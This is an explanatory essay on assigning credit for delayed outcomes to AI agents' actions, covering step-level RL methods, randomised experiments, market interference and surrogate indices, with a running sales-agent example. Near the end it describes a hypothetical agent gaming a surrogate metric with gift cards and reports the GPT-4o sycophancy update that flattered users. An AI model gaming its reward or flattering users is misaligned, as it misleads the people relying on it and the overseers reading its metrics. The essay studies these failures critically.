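| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.1% | 73.4% | 64.1% | 75.4% |
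| HCAPO | 87.0% | 91.4% | 68.5% | 73.8% |
| GiGPO | 89.5% | 93.8% | 74.2% | 82.0% |
| GraphGPO | 91.0% | 94.1% | 81.3% | 82.0% |
| GraphHCA | 95.7% | 96.9% | 81.3% | 82.4% |

The gains on ALFWorld are large for every step-level method, but the WebShop results are less clear. With the larger model, the best three methods are within half a point of each other, which is less than the variation between runs. Tan and colleagues had reported that HCAPO beat GRPO on WebShop by 7.7 points, but their GRPO scored only 66.1%. GRPO scored 75.4% in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, so the two baselines differ by more than the reported gain, and HCAPO has no advantage over the stronger one.

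All of these methods learn from repeated attempts at one task, but a company gets only one attempt at each lead. It could treat different leads as one group, but then an action's credit would depend partly on which buyer received it. GiGPO and GraphHCA also need exactly the same situation to recur, which almost never happens in email threads. When no situation recurs, GraphHCA adds no step-level credit and becomes ordinary GRPO. The company could merge similar threads, such as those where the buyer has asked about price, but this would hide differences between buyers. Buyers also respond unpredictably to the same email, so a rise in the chance of success would be partly due to luck.

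HCAPO can score the steps of a thread that never recurs, but its scores come from the model's own estimates. If the model associates demonstrations with software sales, it will rate them as more probable when it is given a sale as the outcome, whether or not they helped. Zhang classifies such scores as proxies until someone checks them against the results of changing the action.

### When the final outcome is enough

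Theorists have asked how much an algorithm loses without feedback on individual steps. They compare outcome supervision, which scores only the final result, with process supervision, which scores every step. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) also defines a middle case, in which a checker scores the work only every few steps.

Learning from total rewards can take only modestly more data than learning from the reward for each step. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) studies recorded episodes whose total reward is the sum of the step rewards. An algorithm can estimate the step rewards from these totals, much as a diner can work out the price of each dish from many restaurant bills if the orders vary enough. The paper proves that the extra data needed grows at most as a power of the number of steps, not exponentially.

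Their main condition is that the records cover each action in each situation often enough, even if no record contains the new policy's whole sequence of actions. This could greatly reduce the problem in the earlier example of 20 two-way choices, where only one old episode in a million matched the new agent throughout. If the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, half the records match the new agent at any given step. But if the situation includes the whole email thread, every sequence of choices leads to a different situation, so by the last step only about one record in a million matches.

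*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for an agent that collects its own data. If each episode has N steps, the algorithm's guarantee requires roughly N times as many episodes as a comparable guarantee for step-by-step rewards. This holds when a single distribution of data can cover everything the possible policies might do.

They also construct a problem in which outcome supervision is exponentially harder, even though each episode has only two steps. The reward depends on d unknown numbers. If the agent sees a reward for each step, the number of episodes it needs grows roughly as d², so doubling d roughly quadruples it. With only the total reward, the minimum number of episodes grows exponentially with d, so doubling d roughly squares it. The total can be the same for almost every choice, so it gives the agent no information about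 what to try next.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) estimates that marking every step in a chain of reasoning reduces the examples needed by a factor of about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. Both figures equal the number of steps divided by its natural logarithm. Trainers of a coding agent can often run seven times as many attempts instead of marking each step. A company with 2,000 leads a year can't get seven times as many leads, and it has no reliable way to mark each sales email right or wrong.

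### What carries over to a sale

Zhang proves that restoring the situation before an action, then running the action and its alternative under the same conditions, gives an unbiased estimate of the difference in their outcomes. Restoring only the text isn't enough, because a website or database the agent used may have changed since.

A sale can't be rerun in this way, and without reruns it can be impossible to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. In a sales version of Zhang's proof, half the leads are ready buyers and half are browsers, but the records don't show which are which. The agent offers a demonstration to every ready buyer and to no browsers, and every lead signs. If the ready buyers signed only because of the demonstration and the browsers would have signed either way, offering one to every lead instead of to none would raise the signing rate by 50 percentage points. If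 the ready buyers would have signed anyway and a demonstration would have put the browsers off, the same change would lower the rate by 50 points. The records are identical in both cases, so no credit-assignment algorithm can tell them apart.

The company avoids this problem by randomising offers, but dividing credit better would still do little to reduce the number of leads it needs. Suppose each of 20 actions in an episode can change the chance of a signature by one percentage point, as a demonstration does. The other 19 actions then account for only about 0.5% of the variation in who signs, so allowing for them perfectly would reduce the number of leads needed by about 0.5%. Knowing which leads were ready buyers would reduce it by about 9%, from 14,700 per group to about 13,300.

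Most of the remaining variation comes from events such as rival offers and cancelled projects. If the company later learned enough about these events to explain three quarters of all the variation, using only information the demonstration had not influenced, it would need about 3,700 leads per group. Collecting them would still take nearly four years.

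## How far can randomised experiments solve the problem?

Randomisation removes selection bias because a coin toss is unrelated to a lead's budget, the tone of its emails or anything else that affects whether it buys. The software company therefore doesn't have to record the confounders, or even know what they are.

An agent that randomises its actions still has to wait six months for each decision, and at 2,000 leads a year it would still need almost 15 years to detect a one-point effect. It also has to act against its own judgement: if demonstrations help, withholding them from half the leads loses ten sales a year. Gazi, Guo and colleagues point out in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) that when a system deals with people, trying out actions can harm or burden them, or make them stop using the system. A buyer who gets a badly chosen email may stop replying.

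### An advertising model that learned from clicks

Meta has shown that a language model can be trained on business outcomes when they are plentiful. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that suggests new wordings for advertisements. An advertiser types a text, the model offers variations, and the advertiser chooses up to five versions to run. Meta's earlier models for this job imitated a curated set of rewritten advertisements. AdLlama started from one of those models and then learned from how often people had clicked on past advertisements.

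Raw click rates are a poor guide to wording because they also depend on the picture, the audience and the product. A restaurant with a dull sentence may get more clicks than an estate agent with a good one, so a model trained on raw rates would partly learn which businesses get clicks. Jiang and colleagues instead used records from a tool that advertisers had used to try several human-written texts for the same advertisement. The records gave them about 7 million pairs that differed only in the body text, and each text had at least 2,000 views. They treated the text with the higher click rate in each pair as the better one. They also trained a model on raw click rates, but it was worse than the model trained on pairs at ranking similar texts, which is the skill needed to choose between wordings.

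Pairing holds the picture and the product fixed, but it does not make the comparison randomised. The tool "automatically tests and optimizes" the versions, so two texts may have reached somewhat different people. Chance also affects which text gets more clicks. If the true click rates were 3.1% and 3.3%, and each text had 2,000 views, the better text would get more clicks only about 62% of the time. Errors due to chance tend to average out over millions of pairs, but errors due to differences in audience might not.

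From the pairs, Jiang and colleagues trained a reward model, a network that gives each text a score, r. Differences in score have to predict which text won:

probability that text 1 beats text 2 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance. On new pairs, the reward model predicted the winner about 57% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. However, noise in the click rates would have kept even a perfect model well below 100%.

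The language model then wrote variations, the reward model scored them, and PPO made high-scoring wordings more likely. Jiang and colleagues subtracted two penalties from the score, one for differing too much from a reference model and one for length, because the outputs tended to be too long. With further training the scores kept rising, but the text became irrelevant or repetitive, probably because training was favouring text that the reward model wrongly scored highly. They used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgements to choose a version from before this happened.

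Meta tested the result with a randomised experiment. For ten weeks in early 2024, it gave each of 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an imitation model. The click rate on the advertisers' new advertisements was 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296), at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%. At that level of noise, only an estimated gain of about 6% or more would have been statistically significant, so the true gain may well be smaller than 6.7%.

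The experiment measured the effect of giving an advertiser one model instead of the other, so it can't show which feature of the wording produced the gain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created more variations, an average of 19.9 compared with 16.8. Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, so part of the gain may have come from having more of them to choose from.

A sales agent lacks most of the conditions that made AdLlama work. Each AdLlama episode contains one action, writing the text, and people usually click within seconds or not at all. Two versions of one advertisement are also far more alike than two sales leads. The 5.5 million texts used to train the language model had at least 2,000 views each, or at least 11 billion in total. Even with that many views, purchases were too rare to use, so Jiang and colleagues used clicks. AdLlama was also trained only once,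 on old advertisements, and did not learn from the results of the advertisements it wrote.

### When an algorithm decides who is reached

Even after a company randomly assigns people to two versions of a campaign, the people who see each version may differ. In Meta's A/B tests, which compare two or more campaigns, the delivery algorithm tries to show each campaign to the users in its group who are most likely to respond. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues examined 181,890 such tests in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025). They measured each difference between audiences in standard deviations, and 22% were above 0.2, a common threshold for a meaningful difference.

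Of 3,204 tests that compared a campaign with no campaign, only 0.16% were above 0.2, because the algorithm treats both groups the same way until just before display. The 663 Facebook experiments described earlier also compared a campaign with no campaign.

Burtch and colleagues, most of whom work for Meta, regard the imbalance in A/B tests as intentional, because advertisers want to know how a campaign will perform with its normal targeting. But the imbalance is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether the wording itself works. Using identical settings for every version reduces it, though only three tests in the sample met the strictest conditions. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) reports a field experiment on the effect of social media comments that took similar precautions. The researchers launched all the advertisements together with equal budgets and spent enough to reach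 nearly everyone in the target audience, so the algorithm had little choice over who saw them.

A sales agent can cause the same problem. Suppose a company randomly assigns half its leads to an agent that emails everyone and half to an agent that emails only ready buyers. Suppose also that the emails have no effect. Among the leads contacted, 10% sign in the first group and 24% in the second. Among all the leads assigned, 10% sign in both groups. The second comparison is the fair one because the company assigned leads to the groups at random.

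### Agents that court the same buyers

Randomised experiments can also mislead when one unit's treatment changes another unit's outcome, which is called interference. Suppose a company has two identical sales agents that write to the same 1,000 buyers. Each year 100 of them buy, 50 from each agent. The company upgrades one agent, chosen at random. That agent now makes 60 sales and the other makes 40, so the upgrade appears to raise sales by 50%. But the total is still 100, and if the company upgrades the other agent too, each will go back to 50.

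*Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (2020) describes the same mechanism among online sellers. If a treatment leads some sellers to cut their prices, they may take customers from sellers in the control group. According to *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021), earlier studies had found biases ranging from about a third of the treatment effect to the full size of the effect.

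Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, measured interference bias at Airbnb by running two versions of a fee experiment, one randomising individual sellers and the other randomising clusters of sellers. They estimate that interference accounted for 32.6% of the effect found by randomising individuals, and they treat this as a lower bound.

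If the second agent in the example belonged to a rival, the ten extra sales would be a real gain for the company. But the agent's supplier could run the same trial for the rival, show it the same 50% advantage, and charge both companies for a gain that would disappear once both had the upgrade.

The usual remedy is to randomise whole markets, so that agents compete mostly with others given the same treatment. The company could upgrade every agent in ten randomly chosen cities and none in ten others. If buyers don't shop across cities, the comparison correctly shows no change in total sales. The drawback is a much smaller effective sample size, as in the earlier trial that compared regions.

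Another option is a switchback design, which *Reducing Marketplace Interference Bias Via Shadow Prices* (2022) describes as switching an entire market back and forth between treatment and control. This suits a taxi app, because most rides end soon after they begin. The software company's leads take six months to decide, so an email sent during a treatment week would affect sales in many later control weeks. If each period lasted a year to let these effects fade, ten periods would take a decade.

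### Combinations and one-off decisions

Most agents take many actions, and k yes-or-no actions give 2^k versions of the agent. Ten actions give 1,024 versions, which leaves about two leads per version in a year, and 20 actions give about a million versions.

A factorial experiment tests several actions at once. For every lead, the company randomises each action independently with a 50% chance, so every lead contributes to every comparison. With ten actions and 2,000 leads, about 1,000 leads receive each action and 1,000 don't. If the company instead compared a separate group for each action with one control group, each of the 11 groups would have only about 180 leads.

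A factorial experiment estimates each action's main effect, which is its average effect across all the settings of the other actions. This average can hide an interaction, where one action changes the effect of another. Suppose the agent chooses a formal or informal style for its first email, and again for a later phone call. If the styles match, 12% of leads sign, and if they clash, 8% do. On average, 10% of leads sign whichever style the email uses, and the same is true of the call. Both main effects are therefore zero, even though matching styles produce 50% more sales than clashing ones.

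An analyst who thought to compare matching with clashing styles would have about an 85% chance of detecting this difference from a year of leads. But ten actions form 45 pairs and 120 combinations of three. Even if no pair had an interaction, about two pairs would look statistically significant by chance. Small interactions are also harder to detect than main effects of the same size. If one action raised another's effect by 1 percentage point, the company would need nearly 60 years of leads to detect it, four times as many as for a one-point main effect.

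Some decisions are made only once. A company could toss a coin to decide whether to enter the Japanese market, but it would get a single outcome with nothing to compare it with. It could randomise smaller choices within that decision, such as which Japanese cities its agent contacts first. The results might help it sell in Japan, but they wouldn't show whether it should have entered the market.

### Developers who would not work without AI

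When a company can't run an experiment, it may ask the people involved what helped. A trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, showed that their answers can be very wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to list tasks in software projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, the researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI.

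Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. These results apply to the AI tools of early 2025, and Becker and colleagues cautioned that later models might speed up the same developers. The trial is now more useful as evidence that people can badly misjudge how much AI contributes to their own work.

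METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably contributed. 30% to 50% of the developers surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

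METR (2026) gives raw estimates of an 18% time saving for ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial and 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true saving was probably larger.

Random assignment still allows a fair comparison among the tasks that developers submit, but those tasks may not be typical. Suppose AI saves 40% of the time on half of all tasks and nothing on the others, and all tasks are equally long. The average saving is 20%, but if developers hold back half the tasks on which AI helps, the trial will measure only about 13%. Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. This damages the comparison itself, because the finished tasks in the two groups may no longer be alike. A company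 could have similar trouble if it tried to take a popular AI sales agent away from half its staff.

METR has since tried other approaches, including a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026 (METR, 2026). The median respondent thought AI had tripled their speed, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgements, gave the lowest estimates of value.

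METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a November pilot that randomly gave each participant either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, so that nobody had to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast. The pilot can show the newer model's advantage on this task, but not how much AI helps compared with working without it.

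### Random choices in ordinary work

An agent can also run small experiments during its ordinary work by making some choices at random and recording the probability of each. In the earlier example, the sales agent offered demonstrations to 80% of ready buyers and 20% of browsers, and a plain comparison put the effect too high, at 11.7 percentage points. Suppose the agent had instead decided each offer at random, using those percentages as probabilities, and recorded the probability for each lead. The company could then weight each lead by 1 divided by the probability of the action the agent took.

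| | Leads | Probability of the action taken | Weight per lead | Weighted leads | Weighted signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready buyers, offer | 480 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 600 | 150 |
| Browsers, offer | 280 | 0.2 | 5 | 1,400 | 70 |
| Ready buyers, no offer | 120 | 0.2 | 5 | 600 | 144 |
| Browsers, no offer | 1,120 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1,400 | 56 |

After weighting, both groups represent the same 600 ready buyers and 1,400 browsers. The signing rate is 220 ÷ 2,000, or 11%, with an offer and 200 ÷ 2,000, or 10%, without one. The difference of 1 percentage point is the true effect. The company can calculate this without knowing which leads were ready buyers, because it needs only the stored probabilities. The unequal weights make the estimate noisier. The two groups have effective sample sizes of about 516 and 842, compared with 1,000 each if the agent had tossed a fair coin.

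The same records can help evaluate a policy that nobody had thought of when the agent made its choices. Off-policy evaluation needs the old policy's probabilities, which the agent has stored. Gazi and colleagues write the environment's part of an episode's probability as separate factors, and these cancel out of the weights, so the method doesn't need a model of how buyers behave. The method assumes that buyers still behave as they did when the agent collected the records.

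An agent built on a language model could word the same offer of a demonstration in many ways, so the probability of one particular email is lower than the probability of making the offer. A simpler method is to have the agent list the acceptable actions and a separate program pick one at random and store its probability. The program should also record whenever a manager overrules the pick.

Randomising a small share of decisions loses few sales but can take a long time to reveal an effect, as with the uneven split between two email openings. An agent that normally offers demonstrations could withhold them from a random tenth of leads. If demonstrations raise the signing rate by one percentage point, the company would lose two sales a year and need about 40 years of leads to detect the effect. If demonstrations doubled the signing rate, about five months of leads would be enough.

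## Can early signals replace a late outcome?

The software company waits six months to learn whether a lead has signed, but knows within days whether the lead has started a free trial. Statisticians use the term "surrogate" for an early measurement that stands in for a late outcome. Surrogates arrive sooner and often vary less by chance, which is why Jiang and colleagues trained AdLlama on clicks instead of purchases.

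Suppose 30% of leads start a trial, and demonstrations raise this to 35%. The company needs about 1,400 leads per group to detect that rise with 80% power. Collecting them takes less than a year and a half, compared with almost 15 years for the leads needed to detect a one-point rise in signatures. But the company sells contracts, so it still has to work out how many more signatures the extra trials lead to.

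### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, propose a way to do this with two sets of data. The first is historical and contains early measures and late outcomes, but needn't show who received the treatment. The second comes from a new experiment, which has the treatment and the early measures but no late outcomes yet. The method has three steps:

1. In the historical data, fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early measures and from what was known about each person beforehand. This prediction is the surrogate index.
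2. Calculate the index for everyone in the new experiment.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treated group's. The difference is the estimated effect on the late outcome.

In the simplest case, the estimated effect is the change in the early signal multiplied by the difference in outcome associated with that signal. If trial users have bought 20 percentage points more often than other leads, a 5-point rise in the share of leads who start a trial gives 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or one more purchase per 100 leads.

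The estimate is correct under three assumptions. The first is that the new experiment is free of confounding, which randomisation ensures. The second, surrogacy, is that among people with the same early measures and background, knowing who received the treatment doesn't help to predict the late outcome. Surrogacy fails if the treatment also affects the late outcome in a way that the early measures miss, or if a hidden cause affects both the early measures and the late outcome. The third, comparability, is that the early measures predict the late outcome in the same way in both sets of data. Athey and colleagues prove that these assumptions can't be tested with the two sets of data, because neither set contains both the treatment and the late outcome.

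### Tests against known results

Athey and colleagues tried the method on GAIN, a 1980s Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomised trial had followed participants for nine years. In Riverside, the programme raised the average employment rate over those years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside Riverside's late results and tried to estimate this figure from its early ones, using 13,725 people in three other places as the historical data.

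| Quarters of early data | Surrogate index | Average effect so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 3 | 4.2 points | 10.4 points |
| 6 | 6.1 points | 11.7 points |
| 12 | 6.5 points | 10.8 points |

With six quarters of data, the index's estimate was within 0.3 points of the nine-year result. An estimate that assumed the early effect would last was nearly twice the true figure, because the programme's benefit faded.

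This was a fairly easy test, because the first six quarters make up a sixth of the nine-year average and early employment is a natural predictor of later employment. The researchers could also tell that six quarters were enough only because they already had the nine-year results. With just one quarter of data, the index would have badly underestimated the programme's effect.

The late results also made it possible to test the assumptions. With six quarters of data, surrogacy passed but comparability failed: people in Riverside later worked about 1.1 points less than people elsewhere with the same early records. The estimate could still be accurate because a gap that is the same in the treated and control groups cancels out when they are compared. Without the surrogacy assumption, the data were consistent with any effect from −18.6 to 12.4 points, so they didn't show whether the programme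 helped.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, ran a larger check on 200 Netflix experiments, which compared 1,098 new versions of personalisation algorithms with the existing ones. For each version, they used a surrogate index and the first 14 days of data to predict a metric's average daily value over 63 days. The index and the full 63 days of data led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

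That figure is less impressive than it looks, because most versions had no significant effect by either measure. Of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% also showed a significant benefit over 63 days. Netflix would have launched 65% of the versions that the full results supported, and none that turned out significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix could make up for the missed improvements by running about 53% more experiments, which the shorter tests would make possible. The software company has too few leads to do the same.

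An index can also lead to better actions than early results alone. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used an index to decide whom to target and reports that after the first month, the index's estimates of the effect were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of revenue. Policies that maximised the first one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the existing policy.

In all three cases, the late outcome had an early version, such as the first weeks of viewing or the first months of revenue, but a contract has none. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. The experts found it hard to improve on the short-run version of a metric, but said it may work badly for rare, one-off events such as travel bookings. The software company has to rely on a different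 kind of signal, such as a free trial, and has more reason to doubt that its link to sales is causal.

### When the extra trial users don't buy

Suppose that every ready buyer starts a free trial, no browser does, and the trial has no effect on whether anyone signs. As before, ready buyers sign 24% of the time and browsers 4%. The records then show that trial users sign 20 percentage points more often than non-users, entirely because the trial users were already ready buyers.

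Now suppose that demonstrations persuade another 100 of the year's 2,000 leads to start a trial. These leads must be browsers, since all the ready buyers would have started one anyway. The index counts these 100 people as ready buyers and predicts 20 extra signatures, a gain of 1 percentage point. But they still sign 4% of the time, so the extra trials add no signatures.

The index would also be misleadingly precise. In a one-year experiment with 1,000 leads per group, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 1.8 points, while the interval for a direct comparison of signatures would extend 2.7 points either side of the estimate. The index's interval excludes the true effect, zero, because it accounts for chance but not for the possibility that trials don't cause sales. Sigerson and colleagues warn that an index that captures little of the variation in the late outcome can have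 a very small standard error.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, a review of eye measurements as early signs of brain disease, lists three questions that the statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging a surrogate. Applied to free trials, they are:

- Could demonstrations reduce sales in some way that doesn't involve trials?
- Could trial users buy more often only because they were keener to begin with?
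- Could demonstrations bring in trial users who are not the people a trial would persuade?

In the example, the answer to the second question is yes. Answering these questions requires knowing about the buyers, because the index alone doesn't show the problem.

Using several early measures can help. Athey and colleagues give the example of a misleading advertisement that attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Clicks alone would make the advertisement look successful, but time spent on the website would show that these visitors soon left. The software company could similarly record whether trial users load their own data, which people who are only browsing are less likely to do.

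### The surrogate paradox

An index can get the direction of an effect wrong, as well as its size. In the surrogate paradox, an action improves the early measure, and a better early measure goes with better outcomes, yet the action makes the outcome worse. If demonstrations brought in the same 100 browsers but also made every lead 1 percentage point less likely to sign, the index would predict a 1-point gain in the share of leads that sign, when that share would actually fall by 1 point.

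The best-known case comes from medicine. People who have extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes how a drug was approved because it suppressed irregular rhythms, before later trials found that it increased deaths. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), researchers randomly assigned patients to one of the drugs or a placebo. After an average of ten months, according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), and 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

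CAST had enrolled only patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress, so the surrogate had already improved in the people who later died. Measuring it better would not have revealed the danger. But *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors have wrongly extended CAST's result from heart attack survivors to people with many other heart conditions.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together are enough to rule out the paradox: a higher surrogate goes with a better outcome in both groups, the treatment doesn't lower the surrogate anywhere in its range, and people with the same surrogate value do at least as well with the treatment as without it. The free-trial example violates the third condition. Trial users sign 24% of the time without demonstrations but 21% with them, because the group then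 includes people who are just browsing. The company would have to wait for the signatures to detect the violation.

According to *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025), a successful check in one study protects the next only if the relation between surrogate and outcome stays exactly the same, which is unlikely. Recent methods therefore try to measure the remaining risk. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) uses several past studies to estimate the probability of the surrogate paradox in a new one. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) assesses whether a surrogate stays aligned with the true effect across a range of changed conditions, which someone has to choose.

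The experts at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop considered reversals rare on online platforms but knew of some. For a random group of users, Facebook removed several quality measures, including its clickbait filter, from the formula that ranked posts. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. The experts also noted that platforms stop obviously bad experiments early, so there is little long-run evidence about harmful changes.

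### What happens when an agent trains on the signal

A surrogate can predict an outcome well until someone tries to raise the surrogate itself. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a platform where people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If the platform then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 rises for a reason unrelated to lasting interest and stops being a good predictor of activity on day 60.

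Training an agent on a surrogate encourages actions that raise the surrogate without improving the outcome, because the agent searches for whatever raises the number. Suppose the sales agent discovers that it can offer a gift card for starting a trial, which brings in 300 browsers a year but no extra sales. The index credits the gift card with 3 percentage points and a useful demonstration with 1, so training makes the agent prefer gift cards. The historical records didn't show this problem because nobody had been paying leads to start trials.

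Refitting the index on new data would only partly correct this. With gift cards for everyone, about 17% of trial users and 4% of other leads would sign, so the refitted index would still show a 2-point gain from the gift card. The company would also have to wait six months for the data. A randomised comparison of signatures would work better, and it needs fewer leads to expose a large false gain than a small one. Testing for a 3-point gain takes about 1,800 leads per group, or less than two years' worth.

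Something similar happened to ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind it, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

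OpenAI had tested the update in a randomised experiment, and users seemed to like it. Randomisation couldn't reveal the problem because the experiment measured much the same short-term approval that the training had rewarded. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the positive results. The episode is good evidence that approval can mislead in training, though OpenAI's explanation was an early assessment and did not separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

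OpenAI said in its first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it was refining its core training techniques to steer the model away from flattery. A forum post with the same title (2025) quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a fuller account in May, OpenAI announced tests for flattery before each release and committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when experiments with users look good. These changes make a bad result easier to catch, but OpenAI did not announce that it would stop training on ratings.

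### Surrogates with a lasting hidden cause

In the free-trial example, the hidden cause is a buyer's readiness, which affects both the trial and the signature months later. Some newer methods try to correct for hidden causes with proxies, which are recorded variables that contain information about them.

*Long-term Causal Inference Under Persistent Confounding via Data Combination* (Imbens, Kallus and colleagues, 2022) divides the early outcomes into three successive groups and uses the first and last as proxies for the hidden cause. This requires the first group to affect later results only through the middle one, and it requires historical data on who received the treatment. In a test that combined real job-training data with simulated confounding, the method's estimates had smaller errors than those from methods that ignore the hidden cause.

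*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) presents a method that doesn't require knowing who received the treatment in the historical data, but needs two outside proxies. For a job-training programme, these might be test scores from before the training and a later survey of people's confidence about finding work. On data from Job Corps, an American training programme, the method came close to the experimental results where the standard index was biased. It still assumes that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogates, so it could not have predicted the deaths in CAST.

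Another approach is to estimate the link between early and late results from past experiments. Because each experiment assigns actions at random, customers' readiness to buy can't explain why actions that raise trials also tend to raise sales. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* (2023) and *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) develop methods of this kind for large collections of experiments with small effects.

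Noise can create a false link here too. If one group contains more ready buyers by chance, both its trials and its signatures will be high, even if the action did nothing. Sigerson and colleagues explain that this produces a strong relation even among experiments with no treatment. One remedy is to split each experiment in half at random, then measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other, so that the same chance imbalance doesn't affect both estimates.

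Netflix had run enough experiments to compare a new early metric with the old one on 123 past tests, as *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes. The new metric performed better, and Netflix has since calculated it for 257 tests. The researchers chose past tests that resembled the future ones, because a link between an early metric and a late outcome that holds for one kind of change may not hold for another.

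The software company can't build such a collection from 2,000 leads a year, but the supplier of its agent might. Fifteen similar companies would have 30,000 leads a year between them. If the agent randomised demonstrations within each company, a year of leads would be enough to detect an average one-point effect on signatures directly, and to show whether the extra trials had predicted it.

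## What changes when the outcome is a research result or a funding decision?

Research outcomes are fewer than sales outcomes and harder to pool. Fifteen companies can pool their sales leads because a signature means much the same at each of them, but a confirmed finding can mean different things at different laboratories. Suppose a laboratory finishes four projects a year, a quarter of which produce a confirmed finding, and an AI agent suggests a new way of choosing projects that would double this rate to 50%. By the formula used for sales leads, detecting the improvement with 80% power would take about 55 projects with each method, or more than 27 years of work. It may also take years for another team to confirm or refute each finding.

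Laboratories don't agree on what to count as success either. A paper with hundreds of citations can fail to replicate, while a careful negative result that saves other teams months of work collects almost none. A laboratory that wants to train an agent on outcomes has to choose a measure first, and that choice will affect which habits the agent learns.

Research results also depend on earlier work by other people. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was trained on structures that biologists had spent decades depositing in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The predictions required both the program and the archive, so each has a causal effect equal to the whole result, and the two effects add up to 200%. The Shapley value would give each half. But if an analyst listed three necessary contributors, each would get a third, even though nothing about the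 research had changed.

The counterfactual also differs for research, because another team often makes a discovery later if the first team misses it, whereas a lost sale usually stays lost. If a rival would have published the same finding eight months later, the first team's causal effect is that the finding became known eight months earlier, however important it is.

### Two models trained on citations

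Citations are the most plentiful record of what later researchers found useful, and two research groups have used them to train language models. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) started with 2.1 million papers that appeared online up to 2024. They paired papers from the same narrow field with similar dates, keeping only pairs whose citation counts differed by at least eight and by at least 30% of the higher count. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

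They then trained two models. The first, Scientific Judge, takes the titles and abstracts of two papers, reasons about them and predicts which paper has more citations. Its reward is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The second, Scientific Thinker, takes the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and proposes several ideas for follow-up work. Scientific Judge compares every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

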